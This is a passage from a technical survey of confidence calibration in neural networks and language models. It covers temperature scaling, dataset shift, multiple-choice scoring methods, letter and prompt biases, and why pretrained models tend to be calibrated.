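Matrix scaling includes temperature scaling as a special case, so it can always reach a loss at least as low on the held-out examples used for fitting. But it can also fit the noise in those examples. With 100 classes it has 10,100 parameters, and Guo and colleagues had 5,000 held-out images to fit them. On ImageNet it has about a million parameters for 25,000 images, and the fit did not converge. With the ten classes of CIFAR-10 it has only 110 parameters, and its ECE was close to that of temperature scaling. According to Mattei and Loureiro, later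 researchers found that matrix scaling can compete if the fit penalizes large departures from a simple solution. Its failure in 2017 was therefore largely due to a shortage of data.

Guo and colleagues found that vector scaling's fitted multipliers were nearly the same for every class, which made it almost identical to temperature scaling. This, rather than overfitting, explains why its extra parameters helped so little. They concluded that the miscalibration of these networks was mostly one-dimensional, meaning that the logits were too large by about the same factor for every class.

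A theorem by Mattei and Loureiro gives another reason to prefer one parameter. Among corrections that multiply the logits by a matrix and add offsets, only temperature scaling keeps the top answer for every possible set of logits. If all the logits are equal, the classes tie, and they must still tie after the correction, so the offsets must be equal. Similar tests with a few logits set to one and the rest to zero restrict the matrix to multiplying every logit by the same positive number and adding a common amount to all of them. Softmax ignores the common amount, so the correction is equivalent to temperature scaling. Any more flexible method that always preserves answers must therefore be nonlinear. This requirement is strict, though, and a method that fails it may do little harm in practice. Vector scaling can change the top answer, but it never raised the error rate by more than 0.7 percentage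 points in Guo and colleagues' experiments.

More flexible methods can outperform temperature scaling when there is enough data. Hekler and colleagues found that an accuracy-preserving version of isotonic regression and a method based on smooth curves consistently beat temperature scaling on ImageNet. On four smaller medical datasets, temperature scaling and a close variant were the most reliable.

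### Errors that one temperature leaves behind

Temperature scaling can't reorder the options for a question, so it can't turn a wrong answer into a right one. It can reorder questions by confidence, and so change AUROC a little, but only when there are more than two options. Suppose one question has probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 and another has 0.52, 0.47 and 0.01. At T = 2, the top probabilities become 0.46 and 0.48, so the model is now more confident about the second question.

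Errors in opposite directions are a more serious problem. The previous section described a model that was underconfident on history and overconfident on law. It gave every answer a confidence of 0.8 and got 80% right overall. If every question had two options, its fitted temperature would be exactly 1, so temperature scaling would leave its confidences unchanged.

The errors may also differ by confidence level. Suppose a model answers two-option questions, half with a confidence of 0.95 and half with 0.60, and is right 80% of the time in the first half and 75% in the second. The fitted temperature of 1.88 lowers 0.95 to 0.83, close to the actual accuracy, but it also lowers 0.60, which was already too low, to 0.55. ECE falls only from 0.15 to 0.11, because the fit gives more weight to examples with large differences between logits.

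The results of Clarté and colleagues probably include a real case of calibration errors in opposite directions. A 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a RepVGG network on CIFAR-100 both started with an ECE of 5.3%. Temperature scaling reduced the ResNet's ECE to 1.9% but RepVGG's only to 4.6%. Matching RepVGG's average confidence to its accuracy still left an ECE of 4.4%. When the averages match, overconfidence in some bins has to balance underconfidence in others, so most of the remaining error probably came from bins that were off in opposite directions.

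Temperature scaling is also a useful diagnostic. It removes average over- or underconfidence, so the remaining ECE better reflects how models differ in other ways. Minderer and colleagues used it this way on 180 image models. Several model families that had overlapped in plots of ECE against error separated more clearly after scaling, and the newer designs were still better calibrated.

One remedy is to let the temperature vary. *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022) predicts a separate temperature for each input. The model's answers stay the same because all of an input's logits are still divided by one positive number, but the scaling is no longer linear, so the theorem does not apply. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) sets the temperature according to how a prediction's confidence ranks among the others. This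 could help the model with errors at 0.95 and 0.60, but not the one that gives history and law the same confidence.

The labels can also distort the fit. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) considers images on which human annotators disagree. If 60% of annotators see a cat in each of 100 photographs and the dataset records only the majority label, a model that answers "cat" every time is scored as always correct. Fitting the temperature then pushes the model's confidence towards 1, even though 40% of annotators disagree with each answer.

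### When the data change

A fitted temperature works less well the less the held-out examples resemble the inputs the model later receives. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested this by fitting T on clean data and then corrupting the test data. They corrupted images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities. They also randomly replaced categories in the company Criteo's online advertising records, where the task was to predict clicks. The table gives the ECE across the corrupted versions. Its last column is for an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained networks.

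| Corrupted data | Unscaled | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| Criteo advertisements, median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 |

On images, the old temperature gave better calibration than no scaling, but the error was still large under heavy corruption. On the advertisements, the old temperature made calibration worse.

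Temperature scaling can worsen the calibration of the underconfident newer image models when images are corrupted. Fitting T makes these models more confident, and Hekler and colleagues found that this cut ConvNeXt's ECE on ImageNet from 0.094 to 0.016. However, corruption usually lowers accuracy more than confidence, so a model that starts out underconfident has some margin before it becomes overconfident. Temperature scaling removes that margin. It raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at the second-highest level of corruption and by 0.034 at the highest. ResNet and the Vision Transformer still benefited on new and harder sets of photographs, so the effect depends partly on whether a model was originally overconfident or underconfident.

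Sometimes the fitted temperature has almost no effect on calibration error. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for satellite images, one model had an ECE of 0.400 under moderately heavy simulated cloud, and 0.403 after temperature scaling fitted on clear images.

Changing the held-out data can help more than changing the method. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic changes in the data, such as a new hospital scanner or a different region. They added unrelated photographs of textures to the calibration set, about one for every ten ordinary images. Temperature scaling with these extra images was among the best methods on changed data, and at least as good as a more complex method designed for the purpose. This is probably because no class is right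 for a picture of fabric, so fitting the temperature on such images lowers confidence. That would also explain why calibration often got worse on data that had not changed. For ensembles, the extra images often made calibration worse on both kinds of data.

### Fitted temperature and sampling temperature

The temperature setting that makes a language model's text more or less varied uses the same formula, with the vocabulary as the label set. A user or developer chooses that setting by hand, whereas temperature scaling fits the temperature to labelled data to make confidence match accuracy.

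A classifier returns its top class, so a fitted temperature changes only the confidence attached to the answer. A language model usually draws the next token at random from its predicted probabilities, so temperature can also change the output. With logits of 5, 2, 1 and 0 for four tokens, it would pick the top one 93% of the time at T = 1 but only 61% of the time at T = 2.5. The guarantee of unchanged accuracy therefore doesn't apply to sampled text. Changing the temperature at every token also differs from applying it to the probabilities of whole texts. Mattei and Loureiro give an example in which a higher per-token temperature makes the text as a whole less varied.

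A sampling temperature of zero makes a program always choose the most probable token. The repeatable output is not evidence that the model is certain, because a top token with a probability of only 0.40 still appears every time. To measure a model's confidence, we therefore need to know which temperature, if any, was used to compute the probabilities. Researchers have also fitted temperatures to language models' answers to multiple-choice questions, where there are few labels and the correct option is known.

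## How multiple-choice questions give a language model a fixed set of labels

ECE and temperature scaling are easiest to apply when there is a short list of possible answers, and a multiple-choice question supplies one. The prompt shows a question with lettered options and ends with "Answer:". We then read the logits of A, B, C and D as the next token and ignore the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose the question asks which planet is closest to the Sun, and the options are Venus, Mercury, Mars and Earth:

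| | A | B | C | D | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token probability | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Renormalised | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.08 | |

Renormalising means dropping the last column and dividing the other probabilities by their sum, 0.75. The model's answer is B, Mercury, with a confidence of 0.72. Applying softmax to the four logits alone gives the same result, so the model now works like any four-class classifier. It doesn't matter whether we apply a temperature before or after dropping the other tokens.

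The 0.25 we threw away might belong to "The", to a line break or to "Mercury" written out. The confidence of 0.72 is therefore the probability of B given that the next token is one of the four letters. If the letters had shared only 0.00075 in the same proportions, the confidence would still be 0.72. Totals this small can occur in practice. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models choose numbers, found that the probability of getting a valid number ranged from nearly 1 to below 0.0001 across instruction-tuned models and prompts.

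Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, showed how misleading the renormalised values can be. They quoted a reading question to three Qwen3 models, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, then asked the models to forecast how many of 100 readers would get it right, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The models nearly always began by answering the quoted question. In one example, the five numbers had a combined probability of about five in a trillion. Renormalising still produced normal-looking forecasts, but their average AUROC was 0.49, no better than chance. When they started the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the AUROC rose to 0.62. A low combined probability is a warning sign, but it does not always make the scores useless. In another test, "True" and "False" typically had a combined probability below one in ten million, yet their renormalised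 values ranked correct answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.86.

### Scoring the text of each option

We can also score the text of each option instead of its letter, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Every extra token multiplies the total by a number below one, which favours short answers. Suppose there are two options. One is a single token with a probability of 0.20, and the other has four tokens, each with a probability of 0.60. The longer option's total is 0.60⁴ = 0.13, so the model picks the shorter one, with a confidence of 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.13) = 0.61.

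The usual remedy is length normalisation, which raises the probability of an option with n tokens to the power 1/n. The scores become 0.20 and 0.60, so the longer option ranks first, with a confidence of 0.75. The order can change because this is like giving each option its own temperature, equal to its length. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list how length is treated among the choices that affect measured confidence, even on multiple-choice questions.

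Different wordings of the same answer also compete for probability. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) give the example of someone who wants to submerge himself in water and can choose between a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A language model may give much of its probability to "bathtub", a good answer that isn't on the list. That leaves little for the rare phrase "whirlpool bath", so "puddle" can score higher. GPT-3 also ranked "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranked "Canada" higher when "U.S. of A." replaced "USA".

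Their correction divides each option's probability by its probability after a short, generic prompt. The generic prompt for possible endings to "The bar closed because" is "because". The result measures how much the question raises the option's probability, so a rare phrase is no longer at a disadvantage. The correction raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy on OpenBookQA's science questions from 33.2% to 58.0%. It lowered accuracy on ARC Easy, another science test, from 73.5% to 63.3%, perhaps because the right answers there tend to be common phrases.

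Holtzman and colleagues also tested their explanation by reversing the order and scoring the same sentence, "the bar closed", after each possible cause. Changing "it was 3 AM" to "it was 3:30 AM" made the option about 55 times less probable in the original order, but made almost no difference in the reversed order. This is good evidence that wording matters, but the accuracy results are less convincing. Reversing the order improved plain probability scoring for only four of the eight model sizes, and the largest model's accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.6%.

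*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that competition between wordings can't change which option ranks first if the total probability of all unlisted answers is smaller than the gap between the top two options. It can still change the confidence. Suppose the options have probabilities of 0.50, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03, and unlisted text has the other 0.20. The top option's renormalised confidence is 0.625, but it should be 0.70 if all the unlisted text meant the same as the top option, and 0.50 if it all meant the same as the second.

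Letter scoring largely avoids both problems because every label is a single token with one spelling, but the model has to match each letter to the right option.

### Two early transfers

In 2020, two groups applied ECE and temperature scaling to pretrained language models in different ways. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, turned BERT and RoBERTa into classifiers by fine-tuning them on three tasks: deciding whether one sentence implies another, whether two questions mean the same thing, and which of four sentences best continues a description. For each task, they tested the models on data from the same source as the training data and on a harder dataset from another source. They also tried label smoothing, moving 10% of the target probability to the wrong classes during training. The table gives RoBERTa's ECE in percent, averaged over five training runs.

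| Test data | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implication, familiar (SNLI) | 1.93 | 0.84 | 6.38 |
| Same meaning, familiar (QQP) | 2.33 | 0.88 | 6.11 |
| Continuation, familiar (SWAG) | 1.76 | 0.76 | 8.81 |
| Implication, new (MNLI) | 3.62 | 1.46 | 4.50 |
| Same meaning, new (TwitterPPDB) | 9.55 | 7.86 | 8.91 |
| Continuation, new (HellaSWAG) | 11.93 | 11.22 | 2.14 |

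On familiar data, RoBERTa was already well calibrated, and temperature scaling cut the remaining calibration error by more than half. Temperature scaling hardly helped on HellaSWAG, where RoBERTa's accuracy was only 42%, compared with 82% on SWAG. The best temperature was 1.10 for SWAG but 2.77 for HellaSWAG. Label smoothing worked much better on HellaSWAG, probably because it leaves the model underconfident on familiar data, so the model is less overconfident when its accuracy drops. Label smoothing helped RoBERTa substantially only on HellaSWAG, but it helped BERT on all three new datasets.

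Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, kept their models as text generators. They studied T5, BART and GPT-2, but ran most of their experiments on UnifiedQA, a version of T5 trained further on question answering. The input showed the lettered options, but they scored the text of each option and renormalised the scores over the list. UnifiedQA answered 76.9% of the main test questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.095, and 43.7% of a harder set, with an ECE of 0.222. Most of its confidences were close to 0 or 1.

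They computed ECE over all candidate answers, which usually gives lower values than scoring only the top answer. The contrast with RoBERTa's ECE of about 0.02 on familiar data is therefore probably larger than it looks.

Their first repair was to train the model further with a margin loss, which penalizes it unless the correct option's score is well above the others. They then tried three additions to this retrained model, separately and together:

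| | ECE, main tests | ECE, harder test |
|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA | 0.095 | 0.222 |
| Retrained with margin loss | 0.057 | 0.144 |
| Retrained, temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.075 |
| Retrained, several wordings per option | 0.051 | 0.122 |
| Retrained, Wikipedia text added to the question | 0.051 | 0.130 |
| Retrained, all three additions | 0.044 | 0.079 |

Calibration was harder here than for Desai and Durrett partly because UnifiedQA had learned to produce the right answer's text without directly comparing it with the other options. The success of the margin loss supports this explanation. Calibration was also difficult because an option's probability depended on its wording. In one example, replacing "devoted" with "dedicated" raised the probability from 0.04 to 0.94. Jiang and colleagues therefore generated several wordings of each option by translating it into German and back, and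 added up the probabilities of these wordings.

Jiang and colleagues also fitted the temperature on different datasets from the ones they tested it on. With all three additions, the fitted temperature was 1.35, but 1.13 would have been best for the main tests, so the correction left the model underconfident. They also tried questions whose answers are phrases in a passage. These questions have no list of options, so the researchers first had to generate a list of likely phrases, and temperature scaling reduced ECE only from 0.114 to 0.107.

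### Spaces, letters and positions

The results of letter scoring also depend on which token represents each letter. Many vocabularies contain one token for "B" and another for "B" with a space before it. If the prompt ends with "Answer:", the token with the space is the natural continuation, but if it ends with "Answer: ", the prompt already contains the space and we read the plain letter. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares the two on 15 models. On MMLU, including the space in the letter's token gave higher accuracy for every model and lower ECE for 12 of them. Gemma 3 4B's ECE fell from 7.4% to 1.7%. The top-ranked model also changed, from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct with the plain letter to Qwen 2.5 72B with the space included.

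Comparisons with other papers still require care. For the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B, *Mind the Gap* reports an ECE of 0.20, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report 0.38 without the chat format, at almost the same accuracy. The ECEs probably differ because one paper uses all-options scoring and the other uses top-answer scoring.

Models can also be biased toward certain letters. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) gave LLaMA-30B 1,000 MMLU questions, with each letter correct 250 times. The model chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. On the full benchmark, its accuracy was 53.1%. Moving every correct answer to A raised this to 68.2%, and moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%. The 20 models in the study date from 2023 or earlier and were biased toward different letters, so these figures are weak evidence of how large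 the bias is in newer models.

A model that prefers A may favour the letter or whichever option comes first. Zheng and colleagues separated these explanations by shuffling the letters, so that the first option might be labelled C, and by removing the letters. For GPT-3.5, they measured how much accuracy varied with the correct option's letter or position. The standard deviation was 5.5 percentage points with the usual letters, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters. The letters therefore caused most of the bias in GPT-3.5, though some other models also favoured certain positions.

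Letter bias can stay hidden in an overall ECE, because overconfidence on A and underconfidence on D can cancel. Temperature scaling cannot correct it.

Zheng and colleagues instead estimated the preference and removed it. They took a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and rotated the options so that each text appeared once under every letter. Averaging a letter's log-probability over a full rotation cancels the effect of the texts and leaves the model's preference for the letter, called its prior. Estimating the prior doesn't require the correct answers. For the remaining questions, they divided each letter's probability by its average prior and renormalised. Suppose the priors for A to D are 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and the model gives the options in a question probabilities of 0.45, 0.35, 0.12 and 0.08. The corrected values are about 0.30, 0.32, 0.16 and 0.22, so the answer changes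 from A to B. In their tests, most of the answers that changed had low confidence before the correction.

Dividing by a prior is the same as adding a fixed offset to each letter's logit, so this method is vector scaling with offsets and no multipliers. It assumes that the model's preference for certain letters is similar across questions. Zheng and colleagues found that the preference was roughly the same across subjects, but that adding worked examples to the prompt could change it. LLaMA-30B avoided C without examples and favoured it with five.

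### Bias from the prompt

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) had already proposed a similar correction, in *Calibrate Before Use*, for the effect of examples in the prompt. They gave GPT-3 a few labelled film reviews and asked it to classify a new one as positive or negative. With one set of four examples, changing only their order moved accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. The model tended to repeat labels that appeared often or near the end of the prompt. When three positive examples preceded a negative one, it classified nearly 90% of the reviews as negative. It also predicted labels more often if they were common words on the web.

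For one prompt, these biases mostly shifted all the probabilities in the same direction. Calling a review positive only when its probability of being positive exceeded 0.68, instead of 0.50, would have given 94% accuracy. Zhao and colleagues estimated the shift without labelled data by replacing the review with "N/A", which should favour neither label. In one example, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. To correct for the shift, they divided each label's probability for a review by that label's probability for such inputs. In this example, a review with a 60% probability of being positive would become slightly more likely to be negative than positive, because 0.60/0.618 is less than 0.40/0.382.

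Contextual calibration, which Zhao and colleagues compare to zeroing a weighing scale, makes the labels equally likely for an empty input. With four examples in the prompt, it raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy on a news topic task from 61.0% to 85.9%. They note that the method differs from calibration in the statistical sense, and they report accuracy instead of ECE. Making the labels equally likely for an empty input does not guarantee that confidence matches accuracy.

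Inputs such as "N/A" are not always neutral. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of asking whether a sentence answers a question. If the question and the sentence are both "N/A", they match, so the model favours "yes", and correcting for this preference adds a new bias.

### When the model writes a different answer

Chat models bring a further problem, because they often start with a phrase such as "Sure" instead of a letter. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) asked six instruction-tuned models to answer MMLU questions with a single letter, then compared the most probable letter at the first token with the answer the model went on to write. The two differed on 9.0% of questions for Mixtral 8x7B and 51.4% for Llama 2 7B. Llama's written answers were right 41.0% of the time, and its first-token choices were right 34.9% of the time. For about half the questions, a confidence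 taken from Llama's first token would therefore be for an answer the model did not write, because it either gave a different one or refused to answer. Llama refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, but first-token scoring still recorded a choice for each.

For five of the six models, the written answers were also more consistent than the first-token choices when Wang and colleagues shuffled the options. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were also less sensitive to changes in the prompt. The exception was Mistral, whose first-token choices usually matched its written answers and were about equally robust.

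Even when the first token is a valid letter, it may not be the model's answer, because "A" might begin "A possible answer could be C". In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) avoided this by starting the model's reply with a fixed phrase that leads into the letter. On MMLU, this raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 33.9% to 72.1%, so the low original score mostly reflected the reply format. Qwen 2 7B gained only 0.2 points. Asking for the right format in the prompt instead worked almost as well for Gemma (70.2%), but lowered the accuracy of some other models. Cappelletti and colleagues also report that the fixed phrase improved calibration for every model they tested.

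Newer models can be very confident in the first token of a reply. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found that, on school maths problems, the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely opening token an average probability of 0.995. Forcing the model to start with one of its less likely tokens hardly changed how often it solved the problem, so the first token's probability gives little information about whether the answer will be right.

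## Why pretrained language models are calibrated on multiple-choice questions

Researchers had usually needed a correction such as temperature scaling to get calibrated answers from language models. Kadavath and colleagues found that large base models were well calibrated without one when the questions had lettered options. They tested four Anthropic models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters, each pretrained on 850 billion tokens.

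"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" tested calibration on all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests from many research groups, and on four other benchmarks. These were MMLU, TruthfulQA (whose questions invite common misconceptions), QuALITY (comprehension of long passages) and LogiQA (logical reasoning). Each prompt listed the options as (A), (B), (C) and so on, and ended with "Answer:". The largest model was well calibrated on all five, including LogiQA, which it found difficult.

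### Size, examples and letters

ECE, computed with ten bins of equal count, fell as models got larger in almost all cases. On BIG-Bench, it also fell when the prompt included five solved questions before the new one. The solved questions were from the same task, so they may have helped the model with the content as well as the format.

Larger models were also more accurate, and higher accuracy lowers the maximum possible ECE. Kadavath and colleagues plotted ECE against accuracy for every BIG-Bench task and found no noticeable correlation. But that plot compares tasks, not models, so higher accuracy could still explain part of the improvement in calibration with size.

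Calibration was clearly worse in BIG-Bench's default format, which lists the same options without letters and requires the model to write out its choice in full. This is likely because letters avoid competition between different wordings of an answer. Kadavath and colleagues expected poor calibration for the same reason if the model didn't see the options at all.

### "None of the above"

An ordinary multiple-choice question only requires the model to compare the listed options. If one option seems three times as likely as each of the other three, the model can give it 0.50 and the others 0.17 each, even if all four are implausible. Kadavath and colleagues tested whether the models could also tell when every listed answer was wrong by replacing the last option with "none of the above". This new option was correct whenever the one it replaced had been.

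When "none of the above" replaced option D, accuracy on MMLU fell sharply and calibration on that option became much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose "none of the above" too rarely, and showing it 20 solved examples didn't help.

Good calibration on a list of concrete answers did not carry over when the list changed slightly to include "none of the above". When the prompt instead proposed a single answer and asked whether it was true or false, the largest model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. This is evidence against the explanation that the models can rank options but can't judge them individually. At least part of the problem therefore seems to be a bias against the phrase "none of the above".

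### From lower loss to better calibration

The usual explanation for why these models are calibrated without being trained for it starts with the pretraining loss. This loss is a strictly proper score, so its expected value is lowest only when the model predicts the true probabilities. But no real model predicts those exactly, and a model with the lowest loss it can reach may still be badly calibrated.

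*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which minimizing the loss leaves logistic regression miscalibrated. Positive and negative cases are equally common, and a single measurement, x, is spread evenly between −3 and 1 for negative cases and between −1 and 3 for positive ones. The probability that a case is positive is therefore 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression has to fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these steps. With the best-fitting curve, cases given a 0.75 probability of being positive are positive half the time, and cases given 0.90 are always positive. Logistic regression could be perfectly calibrated by always predicting 0.5, but its loss would be higher.

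A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee calibration. Błasiok and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no remapping of its probabilities, such as replacing every 0.90 with 0.75, would lower its expected loss. If the 0.90 predictions are right 75% of the time, this replacement cuts their average negative log-likelihood from 0.655 to 0.562. If they are right 90% of the time, any change raises it. In the logistic regression example, changing 0.75 to 0.50 would lower the loss, but the method can't make that change because its logit must be a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

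They also proved an approximate version for squared error. It considers only gentle remappings, in which similar probabilities receive similar corrections. If G is the most that such a remapping can reduce the loss, and E is the smooth calibration error (a relative of ECE without bins), then

E² ≤ G ≤ 2E

For example, if no gentle remapping can reduce the squared error by more than 0.0025, E is at most 0.05. The square also means that the benefit of improving calibration shrinks quickly as the calibration error gets smaller. If a model is overconfident by 0.02 on every prediction, correcting this reduces its squared error by only 0.0004. We should therefore expect training to leave some small calibration errors.

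### Does training find these improvements?

The argument also requires training to find any simple remapping that would lower the loss, which is the least certain step. Unlike logistic regression, a deep network can represent such a remapping with a few extra layers. Błasiok and colleagues argue that developers of a leading model would already have added those layers if doing so noticeably lowered the loss. They also suggest that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, may learn a remapping easily, in which case training would already have made the change.

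Both arguments are informal. The proven result is for an idealised procedure that minimises squared error plus a penalty of λ for each unit of complexity. If remapping the predictions adds at most one unit of complexity, the procedure's smooth calibration error is at most √λ. Whether gradient descent behaves like this procedure is an open question.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to language models in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. A base model gives some texts a probability above a chosen threshold. If its total probability for all such texts differs from how often they occur, multiplying their probabilities by the same well-chosen factor and renormalising would lower the loss, so the model is not at a local minimum of the loss.

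Multiple-choice questions are an especially simple case. Suppose the training text contains exam questions, each followed by "Answer:" and the correct letter. A model that gives 0.90 to letters that are correct 75% of the time could lower its loss by lowering that probability toward 0.75, without becoming more accurate. This correction should be easy to learn because it applies to the probability the model is about to output.

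However, errors in opposite directions can cancel. A model that is overconfident on one test and underconfident on another can correct both only if it can tell the tests apart. Nakkiran and colleagues think this is easy for well-known benchmarks, which look quite different. Telling topics apart within a benchmark may be harder, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found regions of overconfidence and underconfidence within benchmarks for several language models.

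### Repeated images and fresh text

The image classifiers of 2017 minimised the same loss but became badly overconfident. Błasiok and colleagues argue that those networks minimised the loss on their training images, whereas calibration on new images depends on the loss on new images. Overfitting had made the training loss lower than the loss on new images. Language models usually see most of their training text only about once, so their loss on each batch is close to their loss on new text.

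Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation on images in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*. They trained a small Vision Transformer to tell cars from trucks, using a dataset of five million artificial pictures. One version saw the same 10,000 pictures 100 times and the other saw a million different pictures once each, so both had the same amount of training.

Early in training, the network trained on repeated pictures had a test ECE below 0.05, although its error rate was still above 20%. It then learned its training pictures almost perfectly and put most of its test predictions in the highest confidence bin. By the end, its test ECE was close to its test error. The network trained on fresh pictures kept a test ECE of about 0.05 or lower. The two networks had the same design, so repetition must account for most of the difference.

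Carrell and colleagues also found that networks were nearly always well calibrated on their own training data. Across several designs, the difference in ECE between training and test data was no larger than the difference in error rate. Guo and colleagues' ResNet fits this pattern, since its ECE on CIFAR-100 was lower than its test error and a network of that kind makes almost no errors on its training images. Carrell and colleagues observed this limit in experiments on images, but did not prove it or test it on text.

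The number of passes over the training data matters because it affects overfitting. Nakkiran and colleagues emphasise another difference. Developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises, while developers of image classifiers often watch the error rate instead and so may train past that point. Language models are also not always trained in exactly one pass. In a separate experiment, Kadavath and colleagues used a 12-billion-parameter model trained on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset.

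The history of image models supports this explanation less clearly. Błasiok and colleagues attribute the better calibration of newer models to their massive training sets, but Minderer and colleagues found that the amount of pretraining data had no consistent effect on calibration. The controlled experiment is stronger evidence because it varied repetition while keeping the network the same.

### Unfamiliar formats

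Strictly, the argument covers only text like the training data. To extend it to benchmarks, Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining data is so large and varied that a base model behaves as if it had trained on the benchmarks too. This assumption is plausible for ordinary exam questions, but the prompt also has to resemble text in the training data.

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) compared four prompts, each with three solved examples, for questions with options A to D. The table shows the average total probability that the models gave to the four letters.

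| Prompt | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and headings, ending "Correct Answer:" | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Plain text, ending "The correct answer is" | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| Instructions, ending "The label of the correct answer choice is" | 0.41 | 0.96 |
| Instructions, with the answer between tags | 0.16 | 0.26 |

Base models did best with plain text, which is closest to an ordinary document. The wording could matter a great deal for a single model. The base version of Mistral NeMo always had at least one of the answer letters among its 20 most likely tokens with three of the prompts, but with the third prompt in the table it had none of them for about half of the questions.

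Müller and colleagues used the first prompt for their main results because it worked best on average across base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models. This put the base models at a disadvantage, but in most model families they still had a lower ECE than their instruction-tuned versions. This suggests that a model can stay calibrated among the answer letters despite an awkward prompt, provided we renormalise the probabilities. Renormalising considerably improved calibration for the base version of Mistral Small 3.1, because the raw probabilities mostly reflected whether the model was following the format.

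Müller and colleagues left out the base version of Gemma 3 27B because none of the answer letters ever appeared among its 20 most likely tokens. Their prompts may be the cause, since Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues scored the same base model on MMLU with a different prompt.

Formatting problems also affect which questions researchers can score. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) started with 3,972 questions per model, but base models often ignored the requested format. It kept 97% of the questions for Qwen3.5 9B and only 12% for Ministral 3 8B. A calibration result from that 12% may not hold for the other 88%. Even on the questions it kept, the base models' ECE changed by 0.14 on average when different text came before the same answer.

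Sensitivity to format might also explain why larger models were better calibrated in Kadavath and colleagues' tests. The argument from the loss doesn't predict any effect of size, and Nakkiran and colleagues found none when base models answered in their own words. Larger models may be better at recognising a multiple-choice question and matching each letter to its option. This could also explain why solved examples help, but none of these studies tested it separately.

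### Harder questions and common misconceptions

Müller and colleagues found much higher ECEs on multiple-choice school maths problems and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, than on MMLU. These results cover instruction-tuned and reasoning models as well as base models. Lower accuracy leaves more room for overconfidence. GPQA also has only 448 questions, so chance raises its measured ECE more.

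Difficulty alone does not explain poor calibration. A model that can't solve four-option problems can still be calibrated on them by giving every option a probability of 0.25, since it will be right about a quarter of the time. High ECE on hard problems means that the model's confidence did not fall as much as its accuracy. This may be because hard questions are rarer in the training text, so the model has had less opportunity to learn how often its first guess is wrong.

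More surprisingly, Kadavath and colleagues' largest model was well calibrated on TruthfulQA when given lettered options. Nakkiran and colleagues expect models to be miscalibrated on this benchmark because it collects questions that people often get wrong, so its correct answers differ from much of what people write. Perhaps the exam format makes the correct answer a more likely continuation than the popular one, since answer keys are more reliable than casual writing.

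If calibration comes from training to predict human text, the model's probabilities describe what tends to follow a question in that text, and they match the truth only as far as the text does. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't separate "the truth" from "what humans say". If most answer keys contained the same mistake, a model could lower its loss by assigning it a high probability.

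### Answering without options

A model can be perfectly calibrated on a multiple-choice question without knowing the answer. Suppose we ask for the birthday of someone who never appears in the training data and offer four dates. A calibrated model gives each date a probability of 0.25 and is right 25% of the time. Without the options, it should give each day of the year a probability of about 1/365, and it will be right about 0.3% of the time. The options raise its accuracy without changing its knowledge or calibration.

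Kalai and colleagues proved a more general result about such errors. They compare generating a statement with the easier task of classifying statements as valid or not, using the model's own probabilities. When half the statements are valid and half are random errors, the result is

error rate when generating ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

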